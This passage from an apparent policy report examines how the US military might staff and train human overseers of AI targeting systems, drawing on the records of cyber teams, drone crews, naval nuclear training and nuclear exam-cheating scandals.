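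Two of the new participants, Army Cyber Command and the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, do work that depends heavily on knowledge of particular systems. But the guarantee covers only the unit, not the job, so a lieutenant who has learned how a Patriot battery's automatic mode goes wrong could return as a captain with mostly administrative duties. Commanders set their own criteria for choosing officers, so they could favour technical skill. The added stability leaves the Army with fewer officers free to fill gaps elsewhere and gives the officers experience of fewer parts of the Army.

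Civilians can stay in one post for decades, which makes them the best source of long-term knowledge about a system. They are particularly well suited to testing, but they can't command and are harder to send to a war zone than soldiers. The higher pay in the DCIPS tables would not automatically help, because it covers only three roles, all in cyber operations and none in AI testing. A service would first have to create a similar supplement for testers, then convince applicants that the jobs were safe after the civilian cuts of 2025.

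Reserve service lets a force keep, part-time, some people it cannot afford full-time. An engineer can earn a company salary and still serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year. At about 38 days a year, someone new to the work would need almost six years to reach the 219 days that a full-time reviewer was assumed to work in one year. Reserve service therefore works mostly for people who already know the system from active duty or from building it. Reserve units also have turnover, and preliminary work for a RAND study found considerable instability in them, even among their leaders. The reservists who know a targeting system best may also work for the company that sells it, which would give them the same conflict of interest as its contractors.

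## Cyber forces and drone crews as precedents

In the past twenty years, the American military has built two large specialist workforces almost from scratch, one for cyber operations and one to fly drones. It needed both quickly, and many of the people it wanted could earn more elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited both repeatedly, so the public record of what went wrong is unusually good.

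### 133 teams

U.S. Cyber Command, the headquarters for American military operations in computer networks, began work in 2010 with some people and equipment from the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency. In 2012 the Pentagon planned a Cyber Mission Force of 133 teams with nearly 6,200 military, civilian and contractor staff, or about 47 per team. Some teams would attack enemy networks in support of other commands, some would defend the country against serious cyberattacks, and the rest would protect the military's own networks.

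The services began forming the teams in 2013, and the Pentagon said in October 2016 that all 133 had reached an initial capability. In May 2018, about five months ahead of the deadline, Cyber Command announced that all had reached full operational capability, meaning that evaluators judged each team able to do its job as designed.

By November 2018, many of those teams no longer had all the trained people they needed, according to GAO's *DOD Training* (2019). The services had moved some people between teams, which weakened the teams they left. Security clearances were slow, and busy teams had little time to train. Cyber Command's leaders had also put full operational capability ahead of readiness, which requires enough trained people across the whole force at the same time. Reported readiness was improving by the time GAO published.

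*United States Cyber Force* (2024), a study from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws on more than 75 interviews with serving and retired officers. An anonymous Army captain described a "farcical shell game" in which the Army moved the same soldiers from newly certified teams to new ones until every team had passed. An anonymous colonel said that certified teams often had only 67 to 75 percent of their people. If that held for the whole force, it had about 4,150 to 4,650 people instead of the 6,200 it was supposed to have.

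FDD wants a separate cyber service and chose which officers to quote, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these practices were. But GAO, which has no stake in a new service, also found that people had moved between teams.

Certifications also went out of date. Cyber Command's manual required a team to recertify every two years, or after replacing at least half its members. A team that lost a third of its people in a year, about the normal rate for the US military, could therefore keep its certification. To fix this, Cyber Command gave every person in the force a unique identifier so that it could see who had moved. A military that announces how many targeting cells have an expert on the software should do the same, because otherwise two headquarters could count the same expert.

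The force's training was also in some doubt. Between 2013 and 2018, its members made about 700 requests to skip courses because of their experience, and about 85 percent of applicants got at least one exemption. Exempting experienced people from beginner's courses is sensible, but the services had no firm basis for deciding what experience was equivalent, because Cyber Command had not listed the tasks that each foundational course should teach. Cyber Command also had no plan for setting up the independent assessors who were meant to judge whole teams.

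### What the services got for their training

Interactive on-net operators, who work by hand inside an adversary's network, were the most expensive people to train. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) reports that qualifying took from one to nearly three years and cost between $220,000 and $500,000 per person. The time was harder to find than the money, because the training was cheap by military standards. FDD cites a RAND estimate of $5.6 million to $10.9 million for a fighter pilot's initial training.

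The services differed widely in how long they could keep an operator after training. The last column of the table shows how many new operators each service would need to train every year to keep 100 in post if everyone left as soon as they could.

| Service | Time owed after training, 2022 | New operators a year per 100 in post |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Air Force | 3 years | 33 |
| Army, enlisted | About 2.4 years (GAO estimate) | 41 |
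| Army, officers | About 1.9 years (GAO estimate) | 53 |
| Marine Corps | None, but about 13 months usually left on first contract | 92 |

This is the worst case, since many operators stay longer than they have to. At the quoted prices, maintaining a force of 100 operators would cost $7 million to $17 million a year on the Navy's terms and $20 million to $46 million on the Marine Corps'. The Army's position was worse than the table shows. Its regulations did not list the operator course, so career counsellors could not determine how much service a graduate owed, and some officers left soon after a year of training that had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

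This problem was easy to fix, but the cyber force was already a decade old when the services fixed it. The Marine Corps set a service obligation in January 2023, the Army had done so for both officers and enlisted soldiers by February 2024, and GAO has closed all six of its recommendations. A service that plans a long course for AI testers could write the obligation into its regulations before the first class starts.

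Overall staffing figures could obscure shortages in particular roles. In 2021 the Army had filled 98 percent of its posts for cyber operations specialists. Those soldiers filled eight different roles at Cyber Command, and officials there told GAO that three of these roles, all high-value, were critically understaffed. Of the four services, only the Navy tracked staffing by role in its main personnel system. Some whole career fields were also well below strength. The Marine Corps had 56 percent of its authorised enlisted defensive operators, and the Army had 68 percent and 54 percent of its authorised strength in two warrant officer specialties.

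The other services can now track roles too. An intelligence analyst's job code can hide the same kind of gap in AI skills.

The services spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021, and officials said they still had trouble keeping qualified people. Bonuses can still be good value. The Army offered a qualified operator $92,000 over six years, and a replacement cost about $400,000. On those figures, the bonus pays for itself if at least 23% of the people who accept it would otherwise have left. Nobody could say whether that many would have left, because the Pentagon had not set up measures of how efficiently it used such payments.

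Some trained people stayed in the military but left cyber work. An Army colonel told FDD that as soon as someone became skilled enough to be useful, "the service rotates that person out of the team". An Air Force major said that fewer than a tenth of team members had been on their team for more than a year, so the few experienced analysts had to run operations and teach everyone else. Others kept their posts but lost working time. The same study describes an Air Force commander who sent new airmen on a 12-week "life skills" course covering cooking and dating while the mission was less than 60 percent staffed.

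### Why skill was uneven

Cyber Command uses the teams, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit, train, pay and promote the people in them. Each service had its own schools and job categories, designed mainly for its own needs. According to FDD, a new Air Force cyber officer, a Navy cyber engineer and a Marine cyber officer finished their initial training without a common set of skills, and none was qualified for even a basic role at Cyber Command. They could need 18 months or more of further training there before they began the job. The Navy had no separate category for cyber warfare officers until 2023 and grouped them with intelligence and information specialists.

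Common standards alone did not solve this. Cyber Command had set them in 2012, and every intelligence analyst on its teams had to take the same 14 courses, whichever service they came from. But the services still decided whom to send, how long they stayed and whether the work helped their careers. They also paid people differently for the same work. FDD found that the pay of two operators with similar experience, in the same place and largely the same job, could differ by more than $700 a month.

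Promotion requirements probably did the most lasting damage. Army lieutenants, for example, had to lead a platoon before they could advance, and many of the best operators never led one. In the summer of 2023, FDD counted more than 45 generals and admirals involved in cyber work, fewer than five of whom had technical experience in it. Commanders without that experience can still make good decisions, but they will find it harder to tell good technical advice from bad.

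AI oversight is staffed in the same way as the cyber teams. Combatant commands use Maven, while the services supply the analysts, lawyers and commanders who review its output. Two analysts in the same targeting cell could have been trained on the same software by different services to different standards. A common course would help, but the cyber teams' experience suggests that the command also needs a say in who is assigned to it and for how long.

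### CYBERCOM 2.0

The Pentagon's current plan for Cyber Command, CYBERCOM 2.0, is meant to give the command more authority over how the military trains, equips and employs cyber troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls for a New Service?* Hegseth set out the plan in a short email on 6 November 2025. In August 2026 he called it the largest transformation of the command in more than 16 years and promised to replace outdated talent management with a meritocracy, according to *Pete Hegseth Unveils Cybercom 2.0* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

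Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Cloud, Cyber, and AI Capabilities* lists three organisations that the plan creates. A Cyber Talent Management Organization and an Advanced Cyber Training and Education Center presumably address the problems that GAO and FDD described. The third, a Cyber Warfare Innovation Center, will seat operators beside company engineers to test new tools against realistic threats. Targeting software could benefit from a similar arrangement, since an analyst who finds a fault could show it to the person able to fix it. The engineers would need to welcome reports of faults in their own product, and someone independent would still have to decide whether the repair worked.

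The Pentagon told Lawrence that more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since June, when it announced the new skill-based pay. That would be about 1,300 people if the force still has around 6,200. These early results are hard to interpret because some people may have learned a lot in four months, while others may have already had the skills and taken the test once it could raise their pay. The Pentagon declined to give a breakdown, citing security. Given what happened with the 133 certified teams, Congress could reasonably ask for one in private.

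### A service of their own

FDD thinks new authorities for Cyber Command are not enough and that the United States needs a Cyber Force as a separate military service. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) covers the arguments on both sides. Supporters say a separate service would treat cyberspace as its main mission and could design its pay, hiring and promotion for technical people. They also say it would make one organisation responsible for supplying a trained force.

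A commission run by CSIS with FDD published a design for the service in June 2026. It would start with about 20,000 active-duty troops, 3,500 to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians, with an initial budget of $10 billion to $11 billion. All its uniformed members would be commissioned or warrant officers. Two years earlier, FDD had thought that 10,000 people might be enough to begin with, so estimates of the specialists needed can evidently double before hiring begins.

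Two retired generals who led Cyber Command, Timothy Haugh and Paul Nakasone, have argued against a new cyber service. They told a National Academies committee that creating one would take too long, could produce a top-heavy bureaucracy and would confuse responsibility for defending the other services' networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*. Neither opposes all change. Nakasone said in 2023 that every option was on the table "except the status quo", and Haugh led the command while it developed its reforms.

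*An argument against establishing a U.S. Cyber Force* (Long and Pytlar, DefenseScoop, 2024) objects that cyber troops have to work closely with the forces they support, and compares the proposal to creating a separate service to drive and maintain every military truck. The comparison is a little unfair, because most units can train a truck driver and very few can train an on-net operator. Still, specialists from another service may know less about the unit they are helping, which is a real drawback. An article in War on the Rocks adds that advocates of a separate cyber service rarely explain what would happen to Cyber Command.

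Lonergan and Montgomery, who also wrote the FDD study, reply in *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force* (2026) that the reforms could lay the groundwork for a new service. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 against Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to create a Cyber Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?* Her proposal would have placed it under the Department of the Army, much as the Marine Corps sits under the Department of the Navy.

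Any new cyber service would leave a lot of cyber work with the organisations that already do it. GAO (2025) counted almost 440 Pentagon organisations that conduct cyber operations, with about 61,000 military and civilian staff and over 9,500 contractors. The commission would leave the defence of most military networks to the existing services.

The case against a separate service seems stronger for AI oversight than for cyber. Target reviewers have to work in many headquarters and know the local war, and their authority comes partly from belonging to the force that will carry out the strike. Testers are better suited to a central organisation. They could work on the same software for years, and it may help if their promotion does not depend on the units waiting to use it.

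### Drone crews

An Air Force drone such as the Reaper has a pilot, who flies it and fires its weapons, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons to the target. They usually sit together in a ground station, often thousands of miles from the aircraft. Much of their work is watching a screen for hours in case something important appears, which makes them the closest precedent for people who supervise autonomous weapons.

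The Air Force flew 33 "combat lines" in 2008, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). A combat line keeps one drone on task almost around the clock. The New York Times reported in June 2015 that the number of lines had reached 65. Under the earlier assumptions about posts that must always be filled, the two seats on each line require about 13 people, so going from 33 to 65 lines would require more than 400 extra crew members, not counting instructors or the crews who handle take-off and landing. The Air Force's requirement for drone pilots more than quadrupled in the years after 2008, and GAO found that the service struggled to meet it.

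A planning error caused part of the trouble. In 2008 the Air Force calculated how many pilots some of its drone units needed for each patrol, but left out some of the pilots' tasks. Officials admitted that the figure was too low, and the service still had not updated it when GAO's *Air Force* (2014) came out. The staffing calculation for target reviewers, which is based on six productive hours a day, could go wrong in the same way. If planners overlooked the fact that one of those hours went to briefings and record-keeping, the force would need a fifth more reviewers than calculated.

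Short-staffed drone units flew their missions but fell behind on training. In a sample of records from seven Air Force drone units, only 35 percent of pilots had completed the training required for all their missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2015. A review that year found that the Army's drones had a higher accident rate than its other aircraft, and officials told GAO that training shortfalls had contributed.

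In an Air Force survey published in 2011, almost half of drone crew members reported high operational stress. The causes they cited most were long hours and changing shifts, although popular accounts tend to blame watching people die on screen. About 4 percent were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. A 2013 study by two military health researchers, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for age and other differences. The true rates could be higher, because pilots may under-report such problems for fear of losing their flying status. If hours and shifts cause much of the stress, a shortage of crews makes itself worse, because those who remain work longer hours and have more reason to leave.

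The Air Force tried most of the obvious remedies. It had relied on pilots borrowed from crewed aircraft, many of whom wanted to go back, so around 2010 it created a separate career field for drone pilots. In 2016 it offered them $35,000 a year to stay for five more years. It was slow to open the job to enlisted airmen. In 2014 it said it would not let them fly drones, according to ExecutiveGov. At the end of 2015 it decided to let them fly the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, but officers continued to fly the armed ones. Enlisted airmen already served as sensor operators, and a later GAO audit found that these operators were promoted at rates similar to those of other enlisted personnel.

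GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that, despite these efforts, the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets twelve years after the expansion began. The Washington Times (2020) reported that it had had fewer than authorised since at least 2016. In the same article, Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, pointed out that the service had had ample time to train more.

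The Air Force wanted enough drone crews by 2024 to let squadrons take breaks from combat, but an audit found that it was not tracking its progress, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The audit also found that the Air Force lacked instructors and could not predict how many pilots would stay because the career field was too new. The audit is now six years old, so it cannot show whether the Air Force met its goal.

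Any new specialty has trouble keeping instructors. Every experienced pilot who teaches is one fewer flying missions, and when missions are short of people, they usually take priority over the school. The Army's robotics programme has already kept one of its first ten graduates to teach the next class. If the targeting cells get busy, someone will be tempted to reassign that instructor to one.

### Where AI oversight differs

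The number of reviewers needed looks manageable. Three half-hour reviews of each of 5,000 items a day would take about 2,080 staff, a third of the planned size of the Cyber Mission Force. Even if the anonymous colonel was right about unfilled posts, the services put more than 4,000 people into cyber teams in about five years. Many reviewers should also need less training than an on-net operator. An analyst who can already recognise a rocket launcher mainly has to learn how the software fails, and can practise on old target nominations that investigators have since checked.

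Keeping that training current may be harder. Cyber Command updated its list of required foundational courses in December 2016 and again eleven months later. Such changes were hardest on National Guard and Reserve troops, some of whom had to fit extra course days around civilian jobs. Commercial AI models can change more often than that, and reviewers would have to relearn a model's faults after each update.

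A bigger difference is what happens when there aren't enough people. A Reaper without a crew stays on the ground. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the Air Force was cutting its patrols from 65 to 60 because it was losing too many drone operators. Commanders who wanted video could see the loss, which gave the service a strong reason to spend on bonuses and schools. A targeting system with too few reviewers can keep producing nominations, and the reviewers can keep up by spending less time on each. Commanders get as many targets as before, at least until a bad strike comes to light. The cyber teams fell in between, because a team could be certified on paper and then turn out to be short of people when given a difficult task.

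Limiting nominations to what qualified reviewers can handle would make a shortage of those reviewers just as visible. Without such a limit, a service would have to detect the shortage by recording how long reviews take and how many planted errors reviewers miss.

Cyber forces are also starting to need AI overseers. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that its headquarters was watching AI agents work and deciding, daily and weekly, what to let them do alone. For now, a human stays in the loop on all of this work, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Such frequent review is a sensible way to give agents more freedom if the reviewers know the work well enough to tell when an agent has succeeded by luck.

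The new cyber pay scheme does not yet reflect this change. It rewards skill in five roles: cyberspace operator, exploitation analyst, capabilities developer, host analyst and network analyst. None of these roles is defined by supervising agents, although people in all five may come to do it. The scheme could add a payment for finding agents' mistakes, which would give skilled people a reason to do the work.

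AI could reduce the number of people that cyber teams need, and a plan for 20,000 troops may look too large by the time Congress acts on it. The savings would probably come first from routine work, such as sorting logs or writing standard code. Checking an AI agent's work inside a foreign network would still require someone who could do the job by hand, which takes one to three years of training. Cyber Command might need fewer people overall but still have too few of those who take longest to train.

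## Nuclear specialists as a precedent

For more than seventy years the US Navy has maintained a supply of specialists who take a year or more to train. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which is responsible for the reactors on American submarines and aircraft carriers, has trained over 158,000 people to operate them since 1952. In the War on the Rocks article *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, proposed the programme as a model for military AI. Hyman Rickover founded the programme and ran it for more than 33 years. The Air Force's nuclear forces, whose mission is at least as serious, have a much worse record.

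### From recruit to reactor operator

Enlisted candidates are high school graduates who have done well on aptitude tests. Officer candidates have a degree, usually in engineering, science or mathematics. At least two senior engineers interview each officer candidate. The programme's director, a four-star admiral, then interviews every candidate for officer and makes the final decision, according to NASA (2003), which studied the programme for lessons it could apply to human space flight.

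| Step | Enlisted sailor | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical school | 12 to 18 weeks | None |
| Nuclear Power School | 24 weeks, at first-year college level | 24 weeks, at graduate level |
| Training on a working reactor | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Whole sequence | About 20 months | About 12 months |

The sailor's courses add up to only about 15 months, so the rest is presumably basic training and waiting for classes to start. At the training reactors, some of them in retired submarines moored at Charleston, South Carolina, students work about 1,500 hours in six months, according to Joint Base Charleston. That is more than the 1,314 hours a year that the earlier staffing estimate assumed for a full-time target reviewer. Instructors want students to know why each step in a procedure is there, so that they can handle situations the procedure doesn't cover.

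Graduates must qualify again on the plant of the ship they join. Most ships then give their operators a written test at least once a month, and operators must renew their qualification every two years. Once a year, an outside board of four to seven people spends two or three days aboard. It gives the whole engineering department a written test, interviews some of the crew and watches them handle simulated emergencies. Officers must also pass an examination set by the programme's headquarters to qualify as engineers, and must complete a course there before they can command a nuclear-powered ship.

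Sailors can later lose their nuclear qualification. The U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Command Career Counselor Newsletter 3Q25* (2025) tells commands to report serious misconduct, negligence that leads to improper reactor operation, and doubts about a person's integrity.

The Navy does not seem to publish a current failure rate for the training. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, found that recruits promised nuclear jobs in the late 1990s were among those more likely to drop out before reaching the fleet. CNA (2018) reported that in the nuclear field and some other technical fields, women's loss rates between boot camp and the fleet had often been 50 to 100 percent higher than men's. A similar gap at a school for AI overseers would waste scarce training places.

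Nuclear sailors get entry bonuses, special pay and fast promotion. The Navy recently raised the bonus it pays officers to stay beyond their required service, according to *Nuclear Officer Bonus & Incentive Pay (NOBIP) and Retention*. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations describes a steady exodus of trained people. Some nuclear electrical jobs retain about 85 percent of their people, far more than some roles in the other services, but that rate is less reassuring than it looks because a replacement takes 20 months to train.

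### One organisation in charge

The programme's headquarters, usually called Naval Reactors, is responsible for each reactor from research to disposal. It also selects, trains and assigns the people who run the reactors. For military AI, by contrast, a company usually builds the software, the services supply the reviewers and a combatant command uses both.

The U.S. Code (2023) sets the director's term at eight years, which the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can shorten or extend only if both agree. A director who approves a shortcut will probably still be in office when it causes trouble. The Pentagon's AI office has had far less continuity in its leadership.

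In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and training sites. Field staff at the shipyards and training reactors watch work on any shift, usually unannounced, and can stop an operation they think is unsafe. If they shut down a training reactor, it stays down until the director agrees to restart it. People at headquarters wear civilian clothes, so a junior officer who understands metallurgy can argue with a captain who doesn't. The same practice could help an analyst who finds a fault in targeting software and has to explain it to a colonel.

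Crews must also report small deviations from normal operation. According to NASA, government auditors in 1991 read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports that the programme's land-based training reactors had ever produced. Most concerned trivial faults such as blown fuses and loose wires, but headquarters engineers had reviewed them anyway. Other parts of the programme receive such reports so that they can look for the same fault. A targeting cell could similarly file and share a report each time a reviewer rejects a nominated target. If one cell reported that the software had mistaken drainage pipes for launch tubes, every other cell running that version would know by the next shift.

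### The safety record and the cheating

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports that its reactors have run for more than 7,600 reactor-years and driven ships over 177 million miles without a reactor accident. This is an impressive record, but it covers only accidents to reactors. The submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, is not included because its reactor was safe. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a burst pipe had probably caused an electrical fault that shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface.

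It is also hard to know how much of the record is due to training. Naval reactors are small, fairly simple and inherently stable, and can withstand disturbances without immediate action from the operator. Their designers allow only alarms that need a response. At the Three Mile Island power station, by contrast, about 150 alarms were active at the start of the 1979 accident. A badly trained crew would probably do better with a naval reactor than a well-trained crew would in a control room like Three Mile Island's.

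People in the programme have not always met its standards. Crew members of the submarine *Hampton* falsified weekly chemical tests of the reactor's cooling water as far back as November 2006. The Navy found no damage to the reactor core, disciplined 11 people and dismissed the captain and the chief engineer, according to the Associated Press' *11 Aboard Navy Sub Disciplined for Fraud, Cheating* (2015). The submarine *Memphis* lost about a tenth of its crew to disciplinary measures over a cheating ring discovered in 2010.

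A larger ring operated at the Charleston training reactors, among sailors seeking to qualify as instructors. Bradley (2014) reported in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* that a file of past examinations and answers went missing some time between 2004 and 2006 and circulated for at least seven years. The investigation implicated 78 people. The Navy expelled 34 sailors, a heavy loss for a site that had about 150 instructors, according to Military Times (2014). Inspections had missed the cheating for years, and it came to light only when a sailor spoke up after hearing news of a similar scandal in the Air Force.

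In The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*, former officers explained the cheating by saying that the written exams had become harder and harder while having little to do with the skills the job required, and that crews on other submarines took shortcuts too. The Navy called the *Memphis* case a rare lapse. If the former officers are right, the exams did less for safety than they appeared to, and the reactors ran well for other reasons. A test for AI reviewers should therefore resemble the job. A commander would learn more from seeing whether a reviewer can find a planted error in a realistic file than from a written exam on how neural networks work.

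### The Air Force's missile crews

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. The airmen belonged to a bomber wing, not to the crews who control land-based missiles, but the incident is relevant to any chain of human checks because several people in turn were supposed to check what the missiles carried, and each skipped the check or did it badly. The analyst, lawyer and commander who approve a strike can fail in the same way if each assumes that someone else has checked.

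Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads in 2008 over this and another nuclear mistake. The following year, the Air Force began to gather its nuclear bombers and missiles under a single new command. Despite this change, another scandal followed in January 2014, when the service announced that it had implicated missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*, the number of officers implicated reached 92, close to a fifth of all missile crew officers.

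Missile officers spend their shifts underground waiting for a launch order that has never come. Nobody can judge them by results, so test scores mattered a great deal. The Observer-Reporter described an investigation that found leaders pressed young officers for perfect marks while tacitly condoning help for those who would otherwise fall short. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems* reported that Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, objected that there was "no room for error ever", even in training. In a later U.S. Air Force briefing, James also described spotty morale and micromanagement at all the missile bases.

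An outside review had missed all this. In April 2013, a Pentagon advisory group led by a retired Air Force chief of staff called the nuclear Air Force "thoroughly professional, disciplined", according to PBS's *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (2014). More inspections might not have helped, since wider reviews, according to Chuck Hagel, the defense secretary at the time of the scandal, had found too many inspections as well as shortages of people and skills.

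The Air Force punished the Malmstrom officers more lightly than the Navy punished its sailors. Sixteen lost pay and received a reprimand, and most of the rest got lesser administrative penalties, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The investigation produced about 40 recommendations, and a separate programme to improve morale and working conditions produced more than 300. The Air Force made the monthly tests pass or fail and introduced extra pay. Missile officers had long complained of poor career prospects, and a new career path let them spend three years on a crew and then three as instructors or in other, more senior missile jobs. These changes seem sensible, but there is no obvious public evidence on whether cheating fell or more officers chose to stay.

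An AI reviewer on a quiet system could be in much the same position as a missile officer, with little besides a test score to judge the year's work by. If promotion depends on spotting every planted error, reviewers will have good reason to tell each other where the errors are. A pass mark below 100 percent and new test files for each shift would help.

### How reactors differ from AI systems

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers compare AI with nuclear technology, finds that those who draw on nuclear safety rules are quite optimistic. They hope to borrow incident reporting, liability law and the habit of preventing harm in advance. Most of that work concerns governments regulating AI developers, whereas armed forces would have to apply the lessons to software they have bought and are using against an enemy.

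Reactor designs change slowly. The U.S. Navy says it operated 273 reactor plants with 33 core designs over 75 years. That is about one new design every 27 months, and targeting software updated monthly would go through 27 versions in that time. Naval Reactors also avoids changing designs or procedures unless the benefit is clear, so an operator's knowledge stays useful for years. A service that buys commercial AI partly to get the latest model will find it hard to change its systems that slowly.

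The physics of a reactor also limits what can go wrong. NASA reports that the many accidents in the programme's main safety analysis fall under two headings, too much power and too little cooling. Nobody can write such a short list of failures for software that recognises objects or summarises intelligence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An enemy can't change a reactor's physics, but can cause this kind of misidentification by painting trucks or moving them.

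AI failures are also often harder to see. A gauge shows within moments that a reactor is running too hot, but software that mistakes a builder's truck for a launcher may report high confidence, and the strike may destroy any evidence of the mistake. Submariners live close to their reactor and depend on it for air and water, whereas target reviewers and their families will rarely be among those hurt by a false nomination. Naval Reactors can both build reactors and inspect their safety partly because everyone involved has such strong reasons to care. An AI organisation that did both would deserve more suspicion, particularly if commanders judged it by how quickly it delivered new tools.

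AI has some advantages over reactors. One good test can protect every unit that uses the same version of the software, while each reactor has to be built and maintained separately. Practice on old nominations also costs far less than reactor training. The Navy plans to spend $338 million on new reactor simulators at Charleston, and the first class will not use them until the mid-2030s.

The nuclear programme's success depended on organisation as well as physics. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, cites research suggesting that how well an organisation judges risks and runs reliable systems depends at least as much on bureaucratic factors as on technical ones. The Air Force's troubles support this, since the warheads at Minot were very well understood.

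### What could transfer, and what it would cost

Nuclear-style schooling could not cover everyone who uses military AI. Maven alone had an estimated 80,000 users by May 2026. The Nuclear Power School produces about 2,600 graduates a year, so training 80,000 people there would take about 31 years. The school and the training reactors at Charleston together employ about 2,350 people, or about nine for every ten annual graduates. At that rate, training the 347 new reviewers needed each year for three-year tours would take more than 300 staff. The actual number should be lower, because many of the Charleston staff look after reactors.

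Outside examination takes much less staff time. If seven examiners spend three days with each unit, the top of the range for the Navy's board, and each examiner works 219 days a year, examining one unit takes about a tenth of one examiner's working year.

| Units examined | Examiners needed for one visit a year | Examiners needed for a visit after every monthly update |
|---|---|---|
| 11 targeting cells, one for each combatant command | 1 | 13 |
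| 1,000 units | 96 | 1,151 |

These figures leave out travel and writing tests, which could easily double them. The Pentagon could still staff annual examinations for a thousand units, but monthly examinations would take more expert labour than many of the units have. It would make more sense to examine the crews once a year, test each update centrally and send the results to every cell. The examiners should watch people at work as well as mark papers, since the Navy's annual visits and the Air Force's advisers both missed years of bad practice.

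Giving someone authority to stop a system takes almost no staff, but using that authority in combat can be dangerous. McLemore and Jimenez write in War on the Rocks that shutting down a confused AI system may be the best way to avoid killing friendly troops and civilians, but may not be the safest course overall during a fight. The loss of the *Thresher* shows the same problem with a reactor. The authority to stop a system is therefore most useful where the force has a fallback. If an examiner suspends a target-recognition model, analysts can go back to studying the film themselves, provided the headquarters still has enough of them. Suspending the software that guides a ship's defences during a missile attack could sink the ship, so the examiner has to exercise any veto over such software before the ship sails.

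An eight-year term for the director would also cost little and provide stability that the Pentagon's AI office could use, though the Pentagon would be stuck with a bad choice for longer. The director would need the right to refuse an update, since a long term is of little use to someone who can only advise. McLemore and Jimenez also want a leader who will push AI into the fleet with Rickover's determination. That job conflicts with refusing updates, because a director who had promised the Navy a new system by spring would find it awkward to suspend it in March.

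Control over design is probably the hardest part to copy. Naval Reactors directs two government-owned laboratories that work only on naval reactors, and it pays the contractors who run them a fixed fee with no bonuses for finishing early. McLemore and Jimenez accept that private companies will keep leading in AI, and those companies have many customers besides the Pentagon. The military can still write conditions into its contracts, such as access to test results, notice of every change and the right to keep using an old version while it checks the new one. Using old versions for longer would give reviewers time to learn the software's faults properly, but the software would be a few months out of date.

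Smaller countries might use an ally's training institutions if they cannot afford to build their own. Australia had no nuclear-powered submarines when it announced in 2021 that it would acquire them. Its sailors will complete American nuclear training and serve aboard American submarines before Australia receives its own in the early 2030s. Allies that use the same targeting software could similarly share a school and a team of examiners. Each would still need its own commanders and lawyers, and someone willing to tell a larger ally that its software is wrong.

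### A small corps for the riskiest systems

A reasonable reply to most of these difficulties is that a service could reserve its strictest selection and longest training for overseers of the AI systems that can do the most damage, such as weapons that choose targets without approval and software that nominates targets for a whole theatre of war. The Navy likewise never gave nuclear training to everyone who works on a ship, and cooks and sonar operators serve near the reactor without it.

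The military would then need only a modest number of new experts. By the earlier estimate, keeping one software expert on duty at all times in each of the eleven combatant commands takes 73 people. If each serves a six-year tour and needs a year to become proficient, keeping 73 proficient experts in post takes about 15 new people a year. The first Nuclear Power School class, in January 1956, had six officers and 14 enlisted students, according to the U.S. Navy's *CNO, MCPON Visit Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston* (2026). The Army's first class of robotics technicians, with ten students, is not much smaller.

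The headquarters supporting the corps would need more people than the corps itself. In 2003 Naval Reactors had about six headquarters and field staff for each of its 103 reactors. At that ratio, 20 high-risk AI systems would need about 120 people. Including the 5,500 people who worked at Naval Reactors' two laboratories raises the figure to almost 1,200, although companies would presumably do much of that design work for AI. The programme's current director asked Congress for $2.12 billion for fiscal year 2025, excluding sailors' pay, which the Navy covers separately (Houston, 2024). An AI corps should cost far less because it would not need to build or dispose of reactors, but it would need engineers and examiners as well as a school to follow the Naval Reactors model closely.

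Deciding which systems belong on the list would be difficult because the risk from AI, unlike that from a reactor, depends heavily on how people use it. A program that sorts radio intercepts looks harmless until a targeting cell starts to treat its labels as proof. A corps that covered only what the Pentagon's directive treats as a weapon would miss some of the software that matters most. Its members would need the right to add systems to the list based on how units used them, and commanders would often object.

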